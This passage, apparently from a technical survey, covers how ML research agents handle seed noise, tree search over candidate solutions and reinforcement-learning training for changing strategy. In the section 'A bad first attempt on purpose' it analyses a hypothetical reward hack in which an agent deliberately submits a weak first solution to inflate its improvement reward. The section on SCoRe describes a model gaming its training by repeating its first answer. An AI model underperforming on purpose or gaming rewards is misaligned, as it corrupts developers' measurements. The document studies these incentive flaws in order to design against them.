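The shared baseline had the smallest gap, but its sessions also produced weaker solutions to choose from. Both differences from ordinary sessions are fairly clear, since the confidence intervals do not overlap. The intervals for the chosen solutions do overlap across all four setups, so the test does not show that any setup gives a better final result. Brilliantov and colleagues caution against strong conclusions. One possible reason for the contrast with AIRA2 is that AIRA2 also used its scores to choose which solutions the agents built on for three days, so errors could accumulate, while independent sessions use the scores only once, at the end.

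### Noise floors and acceptance margins

The basic remedy is to measure the noise before interpreting any difference. The harness runs the unchanged baseline with several seeds and calculates the standard deviation of the scores, called the noise floor. It then accepts a change only if the gain exceeds a margin based on the noise floor.

*AutoScientists* (2026) uses a cheap version in which the noise estimate needs no dedicated runs:

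1. If the new result beats the current best by more than two standard deviations, the harness accepts it.
2. If the gain is smaller, the harness reruns the new version with a second seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the current best. Otherwise it records a near-miss.
3. If the new result is no better, the harness rejects it.

The next table compares this rule with three others. It assumes that many earlier runs have established the current method's true score and that the seed standard deviation is again 0.6.

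| Rule | Runs per variant | Accepts an equally good variant | Rejects a variant that is 0.5 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain on one run | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| AutoScientists | 1 or 2 | 26% | 34% |
| Average gain above 0.25 points | 5 | 18% | 18% |
| Average gain of at least 1.2 points (two standard deviations) | 10 | Almost never | Almost always |

The AutoScientists rule halves the number of false acceptances, so an agent is less likely to fixate on a lucky variant. But it makes false rejections more common, because a good idea that loses its first comparison gets no second run and is abandoned too early. Requiring the average to improve by two standard deviations also rejects nearly every small improvement, however many seeds the harness uses. That margin suits a final check on a large gain, but it would stall an agent that progresses in half-point steps.

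### Paired seeds and fresh holdouts

Pairing reduces noise without additional runs. The harness trains both methods with the same seeds and validation photographs, then averages the differences between matching runs. If the seed also decides which photographs the classifier trains on, a lucky split raises both scores, and its effect cancels out in the difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between matching runs, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 0.85 to 0.6, and the better method loses 20% of one-seed comparisons instead of 28%. Pairing seeds reduces noise little when the two networks are very different, because the same seed gives them unrelated starting weights.

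Choosing the variant with the best score biases that score upward, so the harness scores the winner again on data or seeds that played no part in the choice. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) applied this to a financial research agent. A loop proposed changes and accepted or rejected each one after a single run on 18 development questions. The researchers then ran the final version three times on an unused test set and compared it with three baseline runs, using a decision rule they had written in advance. The effect of a change meant to cut costs exceeded the noise band, but the effect of a change meant to raise accuracy did not.

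A holdout stays fresh only until the agent uses its result to make another choice. It also leaves less data for training; Hambardzumyan and colleagues, for example, set aside 20% for search and selection.

### Successive halving

Successive halving saves compute by giving every variant a short run and spending longer runs only on the survivors. The garden's agent could start with 16 variants:

| Round | Variants | Training time each | Total |
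|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 2 | 8 | 20 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 40 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 4 | 2 | 80 minutes | 160 minutes |

This takes 10 hours and 40 minutes. Training all 16 variants for 80 minutes would take more than 21 hours, and the agent has 15.

The method tolerates some seed noise because a variant only has to finish in the top half. One that is truly 0.5 points better than 15 equal rivals survives the first round about 79% of the time. But the method assumes that early scores predict late ones. A large pretrained network may learn slowly at first and overtake the others after an hour, in which case the first round would eliminate it. The agent in the magnetic-interaction competition avoided this mistake by checking whether training had levelled off. A harness could compare variants only after their learning curves flatten, but this gives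 up much of the saving.

### A research agent with a built-in audit

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, combine several of these remedies. Their agent runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tunes the training of small networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. In the rendezvous task, the score is the average distance from the target at the end of the flight, so lower is better. In the docking task, the spacecraft must also fly around a forbidden zone. The system works as follows:

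1. Search: the agent proposes settings such as the network's width or learning rate, and the harness runs each proposal once. It labels the result as confirmed, regressed or within noise, depending on whether it differs from the previous best by at least one standard deviation. If six successful runs in a row fail to beat the earlier best by that much, the search stops.
2. Noise floor: the harness runs a fixed baseline with ten seeds.
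3. Reseeding: it reruns the leading configurations with ten new seeds and compares their averages.
4. Acceptance: the average must beat the baseline by at least two standard deviations, and every docking run must stay outside the forbidden zone.
5. Pruning: the harness returns each changed setting to its default, one at a time, to find out which changes mattered.

Jain and Linares let the search rely on single runs because nothing counts as a result until the audit has checked it. Reseeding changed the chosen configuration in both tasks. In docking, the best single run came from a network 128 units wide, which scored 0.33. Over ten new seeds, that network averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.24, while a network 256 units wide averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.07 and was the one the harness chose.

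The noise measured on the baseline was a poor guide for later decisions. In the rendezvous task, the baseline missed the target by 4.04 metres with a standard deviation of 0.26, while the chosen network missed by 0.101 metres with a standard deviation of 0.007. Pruning found four settings that individually made no detectable difference, but resetting all four raised the error to 0.192 metres. That nearly doubled the error, yet the increase was only about a third of the baseline's standard deviation. A harness should therefore measure the noise again once the method has improved a lot. The number of seeds also matters. In docking, the learning rate seemed essential when the noise was estimated from a smaller sample, but not with ten seeds.

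The harness reruns only the leading configurations with new seeds, so the audit can identify configurations that scored well by luck but not those that scored badly by luck. The search also refuses to run any configuration twice. This keeps the agent from repeating itself, but a configuration that scores badly because of one unlucky seed is never retried. Jain and Linares ran one search per task, so it is unclear how often they missed a better network for this reason.

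### What certainty costs, and when to do without it

The docking search took 23 experiments, and measuring the noise floor and reseeding alone took at least 30 more runs. Evaluating whole agents takes far more compute. Three 24-hour runs on each of the 75 MLE-bench tasks take 5,400 GPU-hours, which would cost between $5,400 and about $19,000 at the $24 to $85 that Brilliantov and colleagues estimate for a day on one GPU. They note that published comparisons rarely use more than three seeds, and that the reported margins can be smaller than the spread between runs.

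The garden's runs took about 18 minutes each. The agent needed eight seeds per method, or nearly five hours in total, to keep the chance of preferring the worse of two methods below 5% when they differed by 0.5 points. For a difference of 0.25 points, it needed about 32 seeds per method, or 19 hours in total, which was more time than it had left.

With a fixed number of runs, repeating tests also means trying fewer ideas. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* describes proposed changes by their average true effect and by how widely the effects vary, which it calls the proposal spread. If both the effects and the noise follow bell curves, the idea with the best measured score is on average better than a typical idea by

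E × s² / √(s² + σ²/k)

where s is the proposal spread, σ the seed standard deviation, k the number of runs per idea, and E the expected highest value among as many standard bell-curve draws as there are ideas. The table gives this gain in points for 20 runs with σ = 0.6.

| How the agent spends 20 runs | Ideas vary widely (s = 0.6) | Ideas vary little (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ideas, one run each | 0.79 | 0.12 |
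| 10 ideas, two runs each | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 4 ideas, five runs each | 0.56 | 0.12 |

Testing many ideas once is clearly best when they differ a lot, and the choice hardly matters when they barely differ. An agent whose experiments use few resources should therefore tolerate noisy results while it explores.

The agent should retest the winner before adopting it. Suppose the typical proposal makes the method 0.5 points worse, and s is 0.2. The top-scoring of 20 ideas would appear about 0.7 points better than the current method on its single run, but would really be about 0.4 points worse. Five new runs of that idea would usually expose this.

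The garden's agent has time for about 50 more runs. It could try 20 different ideas once, then rerun the best four with five new seeds each, which leaves ten runs for ideas that narrowly missed the top four. A pretrained network that needs hours of training does not fit this scheme, so the agent would have to set aside time for it.

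## Tree search over candidate solutions

An agent can plan to spread its remaining runs over 20 ideas and still go back to tuning the learning rate, because the model chooses each next step. Tree search gives part of that choice to a program. The harness stores each attempt, a complete script with a validation score, as a node in a tree. A fixed rule picks the node to extend, and the model writes a changed version of its script as a child node. If the rule picks a neglected idea, the model has to work on it. However, the model still decides what to change, and the simplest rules use only the scripts' scores and their places in the tree.

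### AIDE step by step

Most tree-search systems for machine-learning tasks follow the design that Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues set out in *AIDE* (2025). At each step, the harness uses the first of these rules that applies:

1. Draft: if the tree has fewer initial solutions than planned, the model writes a new one from scratch. It outlines a short plan, such as a particular kind of network, and then writes a single Python file that carries it out.
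2. Debug: if a script has crashed and has repairs left under a fixed limit, the model reads the error log and fixes the script without changing the approach.
3. Improve: otherwise, the harness usually takes the working script with the best score, and the model makes exactly one change to it, such as switching the optimiser. Because only one thing changes, the difference in score measures its effect, apart from noise.

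The harness runs the new script, adds it to the tree with its score, and starts again. When the budget runs out, it returns the script with the best validation score.

Each call to the model receives only the script to extend, a short preview of the dataset (such as the number of rows and the column names) and a summary of earlier attempts that lists scores, settings and debugging hints. Every step therefore resembles a context reset with a handoff note that the harness assembles. The inherited script can still influence the model, much as an inherited workspace does.

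AIDE forces variety only through its drafts, then greedily keeps improving the best one. Jiang and colleagues credit its results to persistence in repairing and tuning solutions that other agents would abandon. That persistence helps with premature abandonment but much less with fixation.

### Greedy and UCB1 on five nodes

Suppose the garden's harness has built this tree. Scripts A, B and C are drafts, and D and E are changed versions of A.

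| Script | Approach | Extends | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small network trained from scratch | | 84.1% |
| B | Pretrained network, trained for ten minutes | | 76.0% |
| C | Another small network trained from scratch | | 82.0% |
| D | A with a smaller learning rate | A | 83.9% |
| E | A with a larger learning rate | A | 83.7% |

The greedy rule picks A, which has the best score, and keeps picking it until some script scores above 84.1%, no matter how many of A's children score no better.

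UCB1 (short for upper confidence bound) adds a bonus for nodes that the search has extended less often. In the version that Brilliantov and colleagues tested, the harness calculates this value for every node and extends the one with the highest:

value = rank / (V − 1) + 0.75 × √(ln(V + 1) / (children + 1))

V is the number of nodes in the tree. A node's rank is the position of the best score found at that node or any of its descendants, with the lowest score ranked 0. With five nodes, a node without children gets a bonus of 0.75 × √(ln 6), or 1.00. A has two children, so its bonus is 1.00 / √3, or 0.58.

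| Script | Rank term | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| B | 0/4 = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| D | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| E | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

UCB1 moves from the best script to D, another variant of the same network with a different learning rate. B, the pretrained network, ranks last and will probably stay there. All childless scripts get the same bonus, so UCB1 extends B only if no other childless script scores above 76%, and every extension adds a new one. The rule keeps the search from returning to the same script too often, but it doesn't account for B's low score being the result of training that had barely begun.

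A related formula, UCT, starts at the root of the tree and compares whole branches:

value = average reward + C × √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

Suppose a script earns a reward of 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0 otherwise, and the exploration constant C is 1. If A came first, its branch has three visits and one reward, so its value is 1/3 + √(ln 5 / 3), or 1.07. Branches B and C have one visit each and no reward, so their values are √(ln 5), or 1.27. UCT would therefore extend branch B or C next. It returns to neglected branches because it doesn't use the size of the gap between 76% and 84%.

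### Additions that target fixation

*ML-Master* (Liu, Cai et al., 2025) also uses UCT to guide the search, and adds a limit on failed improvements. The harness stops further work on a script once more than three attempts to improve it have failed. An attempt fails if it raises the score by less than 0.1% relative to the best script on the path leading to it. At the garden's 84.1%, that is about 0.08 points. With a seed standard deviation of 0.6 points, an equally good variant would exceed that threshold by chance nearly half of the time, at least until a lucky score had raised the best score on the path. The limit would therefore stop a run of clear failures sooner than a run of small gains due to chance.

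ML-Master also gives the model a selective memory. When the model writes a new script, it sees the insights and results from the parent script and from scripts at the same depth in parallel branches. The parent's record lets it build on the last step, and the other branches' records help it avoid repeating what they tried. The harness inserts this text into the model's reasoning instead of its instructions.

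MLE-STAR addresses an earlier cause of fixation, a poor starting point. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), agents tend to rely on familiar, outdated models. MLE-STAR instead starts from the results of a web search and uses ablations to guide its refinements. An ablation removes or disables one part of a program and measures how much the score changes, which can direct work towards the parts that affect the score most. In the garden example, a search might find a pretrained network for plants, and an ablation might show that the choice of network affects the score far more than the learning rate.

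Brilliantov and colleagues describe two MLEvolve operations that prompt the model to combine the best scripts from several branches into a new one. The new script still has a single parent in the tree, and the others appear in the prompt as reference text. Another operation shows the model the history of its own branch. In a competition on detecting eye disease, the model identified from this history that its network was memorising the training images. It then stopped adjusting the network and the training objective, and added three techniques that reduce memorisation. MLEvolve also explores less as the budget runs down, and after the halfway point it increasingly samples from the best scripts in the whole tree.

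The evidence for these additions is mostly indirect. With DeepSeek-R1, ML-Master won medals on 29.3% of MLE-bench competitions, compared with 14.7% for a single run of AIDE with the same model. But Liu and colleagues had not yet tested ML-Master's parts separately, so the gain could come from the limit, the memory, the UCT rule or its three parallel searches.

### Medal rates since 2024

The table shows how often different systems earned a medal on MLE-bench. The results don't form a clear trend because the models, time limits and tasks all changed from row to row.

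| System | Model | Time limit | Tasks | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 hours | All 75 | 16.9% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 hours | All 75 | 29.3% |
| MLEvolve | GLM 5.2 | 24 hours | 30 | 39.2% |
| MLEvolve | Kimi K3 | 24 hours | 30 | 50.0% |
| Single coding-agent session | Kimi K3 | 24 hours | 30 | 60.0% |
| Single coding-agent session | GLM 5.2 | 24 hours | 30 | 62.5% |

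AIDE's 16.9% was the best result when OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. Jiang and colleagues note that this is nearly four times the rate of OpenHands, but OpenHands ran on a weaker model, GPT-4o. When both ran on GPT-4o, AIDE scored 8.7% and OpenHands 4.4%. On MLE-bench Lite, the easiest group of tasks, o1-preview won medals in 7.6% of cases without AIDE and 36.4% with it. That comparison measures the whole loop of running scripts, repairing them and trying again, so it can't show how much the tree contributed.

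AIDE also got stuck. METR, which evaluates AI systems, compared AIDE running o1-preview with human experts on seven AI research tasks. AIDE was ahead within the first six hours, but the humans later caught up, which Jiang and colleagues link to the greedy rule. On a task to write an agent for programming contests, AIDE tended to repeat small local patches without finding a new strategy.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested whether a better search rule would help by varying the rule separately from the operators, which are the prompts and procedures for drafting, debugging and improving solutions. The rules tested were greedy search, Monte Carlo tree search (the family that includes UCT) and evolutionary search, which keeps a population of solutions and develops new ones from the better ones. The best combination of rule and operators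 raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%. The rule alone did not account for this gain, since more advanced rules added little with AIDE's operators, according to *ScienceFlow*'s summary of the study.

Using a newer model has not helped AIDE much either. When Chen and colleagues tested it, AIDE won medals in 15.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but its share of valid submissions fell from 68.9% to 55.6%. These figures probably cover only the hardest tasks, since the same comparison gives ML-Master 24.4%, which matches its published result for that group.

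### Four search rules under equal conditions

Published systems usually differ in model, hardware and harness at once, so Brilliantov and colleagues used the same model (GLM 5.2) and hardware (one graphics processor) throughout. They tested on 29 MLE-bench tasks, with 24 hours per run.

They first compared two ways of using the model. In one, the model returned a script as text, and the harness ran it and sent back any errors, roughly as AIDE does. In the other, the model worked in a coding-agent session, where it could read files, run code and debug. Sessions worked much better for strong models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and this was the largest effect in the study.

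The researchers then built trees in which each node was one such session of up to six hours. When the rule selected an earlier node to extend, the agent could read that node's code and a written account of its design, and was prompted to decide whether to refine the design or switch to another. In AIDE, by contrast, each improvement makes one small change.

They tested four rules. The chain always extends the newest node, the greedy rule extends the best, UCB1 uses the formula above, and best-of-N starts every session from scratch. The last row shows Malena, their name for a single session that lasted the full 24 hours. The figures are the average percentage of human entries that each method beat.

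| Method | Chosen solution | Best solution produced | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.2% | 71.0% | 6.8 points |
| Chain | 64.7% | 66.9% | 2.2 points |
| Greedy | 66.2% | 69.0% | 2.8 points |
| UCB1 | 66.9% | 70.9% | 4.0 points |
| Single session | 69.3% | 71.2% | 1.9 points |

No search rule was significantly better than another. The largest difference was 2.71 points, between UCB1 and best-of-N, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.44 to +6.60. UCB1 and greedy differed by 0.73 points and had the same medal rate. The intervals rule out a large effect of the search rule, but not a difference of several points. The rule also has fewer choices to make with long sessions than with short scripts, because a tree of six-hour sessions can contain only a few nodes.

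Best-of-N had the largest selection gap, probably because its independent sessions did not share a validation set.

The single session won medals more often than every rule, by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points, although the lower end of the interval for its lead over UCB1 was only 0.4 points. Its lead in the percentage of human entries beaten was significant only over best-of-N and the chain.

### Reminders, advice and parallel agents

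The single session had a few helpers, including a tool that reported the remaining time. Whenever the agent ended its turn early, the harness prompted it to continue. Brilliantov and colleagues then tried to improve on this setup.

Automatic messages about elapsed time at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the budget lowered the result by 5.5 points and the medal rate by 10.6. The researchers suggest that unexpected messages may distract the agent. This is evidence against unrequested countdowns for strong agents, though the agent with the time tool could already check the time whenever needed.

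The agent also had eight optional guides to common strategies. One contained instructions to detect when recent attempts had stopped improving and then change the model, the data representation or the way it broke down the problem, instead of adjusting another setting. The garden's agent needs almost exactly this advice. On 14 tasks of intermediate difficulty, the tested agent beat 58.1% of human entries with the guides and 58.8% without them, a difference well within noise. It chose when to open a guide, and it had little reason to open the one about stalled progress unless it noticed that it was stuck.

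Adding agents didn't help either. The next table covers the same 14 tasks with the full 24 hours.

| Setup | Chosen solution | Best solution produced | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | 66.5% | 69.3% | 55.7% |
| Encouraged to delegate to subagents | 63.6% | 67.4% | 45.2% |
| Three independent sessions at once | 67.8% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Three sessions that message each other | 58.9% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

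Three independent sessions produced slightly better solutions than one session, but the advantage disappeared when the final solution was chosen. Sessions that could message each other did significantly worse than one session. Messages might spread a bad idea or interrupt useful work, but the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. The three sessions also shared one machine, so each had less computing power.

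### A single session against four harnesses

Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published harnesses on 30 tasks with the same hardware and time limit. MLEvolve is the tree search described above. Arbor has a coordinator that keeps a tree of ideas and sends separate agents to test them. ScienceFlow runs parallel workers and moves to a fresh idea when progress stalls. AiScientist has no tree and works through one conversation, keeping notes in two log files. The table gives medal rates for the solution each harness chose.

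| Harness | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | 60.0% | 62.5% | 44.4% | 17.8% |
| Arbor | 60.0% | 45.8% | 50.0% | not run |
| AiScientist | 52.2% | 47.1% | 45.6% | 20.0% |
| MLEvolve | 50.0% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 22.2% |
| ScienceFlow | not run | 24.4% | 34.4% | not run |

With the three stronger models, no harness was significantly better than the single session. With GLM 5.2, the single session was significantly better than all four harnesses. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor's medal rate was 5.6 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

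MLEvolve did worse than a single session partly because it did not always submit its best solution. With Kimi K3, its best solutions would have won medals on 63.3% of tasks, close to the single session's 65.6%, but the ones it submitted won medals on 50.0%. It submits whichever script reported the highest validation score, so it can pick a weaker script that scored well by luck. With GLM 5.2, its best solutions were also worse than the single session's, at 50.0% against 65.0%.

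The single session is the researchers' own system, so they might have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. To reduce this risk, they fixed bugs in two of the other harnesses and tried alternative settings. Arbor stops after eight consecutive expansions without an improvement, and disabling this rule left its medal rate unchanged within noise (50.0% with the rule and 43.8% without it). A tree of short calls depends heavily on speed. When the researchers lowered the reasoning effort of DeepSeek V4 Flash from maximum to medium, MLEvolve's average rose from 18.5 scripts per run to 62.8, and its medal rate on ten tasks rose from zero to 25%.

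The single session cost more in model calls because it resends its growing history at every turn. With GLM 5.2, it cost about $12 per run, compared with about $2 for AiScientist. The researchers say the hardware costs more than either.

### What the agents did in these runs

To find out why the simple setup worked, Brilliantov and colleagues took snapshots of the code during each run on ten tasks and had GLM 5.2 label the techniques in them. In single sessions, the agent usually built one general pipeline early and then improved it piece by piece. It could reuse its data loading, saved models and validation set, which probably kept its scores comparable and its selection gap small.

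One GLM 5.2 session worked on identifying individual whales from photographs of their tails. By the 17th of 80 snapshots, the agent had settled on a two-stage design. A network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a search found the known whale with the most similar list. In the other 63 snapshots, the agent changed parts of this design by swapping the network, raising the image resolution, adjusting the threshold for declaring a whale unknown, and combining several models.

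The whale agent kept varying the parts that matter most, including the network itself, while the garden's agent varied only the learning rate. The whale agent's work looks like fixation when judged only by how little the overall design changed. Whether a long stretch of refinement is a mistake therefore depends on what the agent is refining, and a rule that counts the steps since the last new idea can't measure that.

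The labels also show that the single sessions moved from a balanced mix of work on data, features and networks towards combining and selecting models near the end, while MLEvolve's mix settled after about the first tenth of the run. The single sessions and MLEvolve also used more rare techniques (those used in few runs on the same task) than AiScientist did. On the eye-disease task, single sessions with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 both found a method that trains on the model's own predictions for unlabelled images, and no other kind of run did. So a single session doesn't seem to limit an agent to the most obvious recipes. However, one of the models under study assigned all the labels, and a rare technique isn't necessarily useful.

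The researchers hypothesize that training models on long coding tasks now teaches them what harnesses used to supply, such as trying alternatives and recovering from errors. Consistent with this, preview versions of the DeepSeek V4 models gained almost nothing from a coding-agent session, while the final versions, which had received more of this training, clearly gained.

The weakest model, Gemma 4 31B, was the exception. With it, MLEvolve beat 42.9% of human entries and the single session beat 32.4%, a significant difference, although the medal rates were too close to tell apart. A weaker model may need a harness that controls when it drafts, repairs and combines solutions. Gemma's smaller context window may also have hurt the single session, because the harness had to summarise the history more often.

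### When branching is worth its cost

These results seem to conflict with those of Fork-and-Flush, where competing branches beat a single run on 12 of 13 tasks. But Fork-and-Flush scored every branch with one consistent grader, while on MLE-bench the gain from branching can disappear when the harness selects a solution.

MLE-bench competitions also tend to have well-known solutions. An agent that starts from a standard pretrained network already has a good approach, so refining it works well. In the runs with GLM 5.2, quality rose quickly and levelled off after about five to ten hours. On Fork-and-Flush's optimisation problems, agents settled on approaches of unequal quality, so starting several runs and keeping the best helped more than refinement.

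Reliable scores alone were not enough to make MLEvolve's tree search win on a second benchmark, NatureBench, which asks agents to beat published scientific results and lets them request official scores as often as they like. With GLM 5.2 and eight hours, the single session beat the published result on 21.7% of 40 tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to MLEvolve because it requested fewer scores than the others and the benchmark counts the best score from the whole run.

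Two studies on another benchmark reached different conclusions about how much breadth helps. *FML-bench* (2025) compared an agent that tests many ideas in parallel, AIDE's tree search, and Claude Code refining one line of work. The agents that explored more broadly did better, but Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and the others on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models may explain part of the difference. A later study, *FML-bench* (2026), found that a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search, and that the diversity of an agent's solutions was not associated with its final performance. Agents that converged early tended to do better, but this may only be because agents that find a good approach early have less reason to leave it.

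The later study offers an explanation that would fit most of these results. Greedy search tends to do better when many small changes improve the score, and tree or evolutionary search when improvements are rare. Because an agent can't know in advance which kind of task it has, the researchers built one that switches to broader exploration when improvement stalls. It outperformed the other six agents in the study, which they call initial support for the idea. The approach also depends on recognising a stall, which Fork-and-Flush's designers found difficult.

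## Training agents to backtrack and change strategy

An agent has to recognise that its progress has stalled before it can respond by searching more broadly. Developers can try to train this judgement into the model instead of supplying it through the harness or the prompt. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), early methods prompted a model to reflect on its errors, and later ones used reinforcement learning to build the habit into its weights. These training methods differ mainly in how they use a finished run to teach the model when it should have changed course.

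### Why one reward at the end teaches little

Reinforcement learning for agents repeats three steps:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times. Its actions involve some random sampling, so the runs differ.
2. A program scores each run, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training algorithm compares each run with the group's average. It adjusts the model's weights so that actions from above-average runs become more likely and actions from below-average runs less likely.

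GRPO, the most common algorithm in this research, gives every action in a run the same credit. It computes that credit with the calculation that Polezhaev and colleagues applied to their critic's comments.

Suppose a developer trains an agent on tasks like the leaf classifier, with 16 runs per task and a reward of 1 for reaching 90%. If four runs succeed, each action in a failed run gets a credit of about −0.6. The table shows one failed run. The table's last column adds a reward of 1 for the first working classifier and for any action that raises the best score by at least two points.

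| Part of the run | Best score so far | Credit from the outcome | Added progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a working training script | 84.1% | −0.6 | 1 |
| Tries ten learning rates | 84.6% | −0.6 | 0 |
| Switches to a pretrained network, then runs out of time | 88.0% | −0.6 | 1 |

When an agent switches strategy but still fails, training on the outcome alone discourages the switch as much as the ten wasted runs. These errors should average out over enough runs, because agents that switch succeed more often, but long tasks need a great many runs. If all 16 runs in a group fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the group.

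In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household tasks. Between 39% and 47% of the runs completed at least one subgoal but failed the task, and so received a reward of zero, the same as runs that completed none. At the worst point in training, over 40% of the actions that recurred in identical situations received positive credit in one run and negative credit in another. The trained agent solved 76.7% of the short tasks and 53.5% of the long ones.

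The group average also becomes a less accurate baseline as a run goes on. A successful web search raises an agent's chance of answering a question well above its starting level, and a failed search lowers it well below, but GRPO still compares the result with the average from the start. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, found that this mismatch, which adds noise to training, grew with the number of turns in a search task.

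### Milestone and hindsight rewards

The method of Wang, Yan and colleagues, called BEACON, divides each run at its milestones, which are subgoals that a program can detect, such as picking up the right object. Each action that leads up to a milestone earns

reward = milestone reward × 0.95^(steps remaining until the milestone)

so an action four steps before the milestone earns 81% of the full amount. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing. BEACON then adds two kinds of credit. One compares the final outcomes of all the runs, as GRPO does. The other compares each action's reward with the average among runs that reached the same milestone, so a later failure does not count against a good early action.

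On ALFWorld, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 4.1% of tasks before training, 72.8% after GRPO and 91.4% after BEACON. On WebShop, the simulated shop, the figures were 5.2%, 56.8% and 75.6%. BEACON still reached 82.8% on ALFWorld when the researchers deleted half of the milestones, but only 74.2% when they placed the milestones at random.

Milestones reward progress, not leaving a bad approach. With the formula above, each of the ten learning rates in the garden's run would receive between 60% and 95% of a milestone reward, before any comparison with other runs, because they came just before the successful switch. In one successful run that the researchers analysed, BEACON penalised an unnecessary detour. That is useful in a simulated kitchen, but trying a new approach also looks like a detour until it succeeds.

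Jiang, Li and colleagues assign credit by comparing the actions in runs that eventually succeed, which they call the hindsight distribution, with the actions the agent usually takes. Two searches with the same meaning but different wording would normally count as unrelated actions, so the method first converts each action and its situation into a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together. The researchers report that the resulting signal can train an agent even without a reward for the outcome. However, the method cannot credit a change of strategy, such as switching to a pretrained network, unless some successful run contains that change or something similar.

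*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its training on tool use gives partial credit only to failed runs, based on the share of a checklist they completed and counted at half weight. The algorithm uses this credit only to compare failed runs with each other, so it ranks near misses above complete failures without changing how successful runs compare.

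The same model's web search training penalizes repetition most directly. The agent loses a small amount of reward each time it repeats a query or reopens a page it used recently. Another penalty grows with every search round beyond a limit, which could teach an agent to give up early. The reported gains are for the search training as a whole, so they do not show what either penalty contributed.

### SCoRe and the collapse to an unchanged answer

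Rewards can also target revision itself. SCoRe, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, has a model answer a question and then answer it again with no outside feedback. Plain reinforcement learning on the two answers tends to produce a model that makes its first answer as good as possible and then repeats it. On the training problems, this strategy earns as much reward as real correction and is easier to learn.

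SCoRe uses two training stages to teach a model to revise its first answer. In the first stage, training rewards only the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't raise its reward by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to revise. In the second stage, training rewards both answers, with a bonus if the second is better than the first and a deduction if it is worse.

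*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that on MATH, a set of competition problems, the model's second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than its first, which the paper calls the first significantly positive gain of this kind. The model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training, while the rate at which it spoiled right answers fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The training therefore mostly taught the model to leave correct answers alone, which counters the damage Huang and colleagues had measured but does little to help an agent stuck on a bad approach.

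For programming, the model was trained only on MBPP, yet its second attempts on HumanEval scored 12.2 points higher than its first. A rival method trained the model to imitate recorded pairs of wrong and right programs. It was almost as good at repairing faulty programs supplied by others, but it made the model worse at correcting its own. The paper concludes that a model needs to practise on the mistakes it currently makes. Since then, models trained to reason at length seem to do much of this correction within their first answer.

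### A bad first attempt on purpose

An agent can earn a reward for improvement by starting badly. Suppose a developer wants to teach agents to change approach, so they have each agent submit two classifiers and reward it with the second score plus the improvement over the first.

| Run | First score | Second score | Second score plus improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tuning the same network | 84 | 85 | 86 |
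| Switches to a pretrained network | 84 | 88 | 92 |
| Submits a barely trained network, then the usual one | 40 | 85 | 130 |

The last agent receives the most reward without finding a better approach. The algorithm makes highly rewarded actions more likely, so this behaviour would become more common over many rounds of training even if it began by accident.

Counting the first score in the total helps only if the bonus is small. If w is the weight of the bonus, then

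total = first + second + w × (second − first) = (1 + w) × second + (1 − w) × first

A better first classifier raises the total reward when w is below 1 but lowers it when w is above 1, which gives the agent an incentive to start badly. This assumes that the algorithm credits the whole total to every action. A developer can also remove the incentive by using the bonus to train only the revising actions. SCoRe's first stage discourages deliberate failure by penalising first answers that differ too much from the original model's.

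This example is hypothetical, and the closest measured effect comes from BEACON. When Wang, Yan and colleagues removed the comparison of final outcomes and trained on milestones alone, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, compared with 72.8% for ordinary GRPO. They explain that the agent learned actions that reached subgoals but led to failure later. On WebShop, where reaching a milestone usually means the agent is on the way to the right product, the same change lowered success only to 67.9%. A progress reward should therefore supplement the final outcome rather than replace it.

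### Imitating runs that recover

Agent-R (2025) builds examples of recovery and trains the model to imitate them. It uses tree search to collect good and bad runs of the same task. The model reads a failed run and marks the first step it can recognise as a mistake. The method cuts the run there, adds a short statement that the approach is wrong, and joins on a successful run that branches off at the same point. Cutting early matters because an agent that learns to revise only at the end of a failed run will already have used up its budget.

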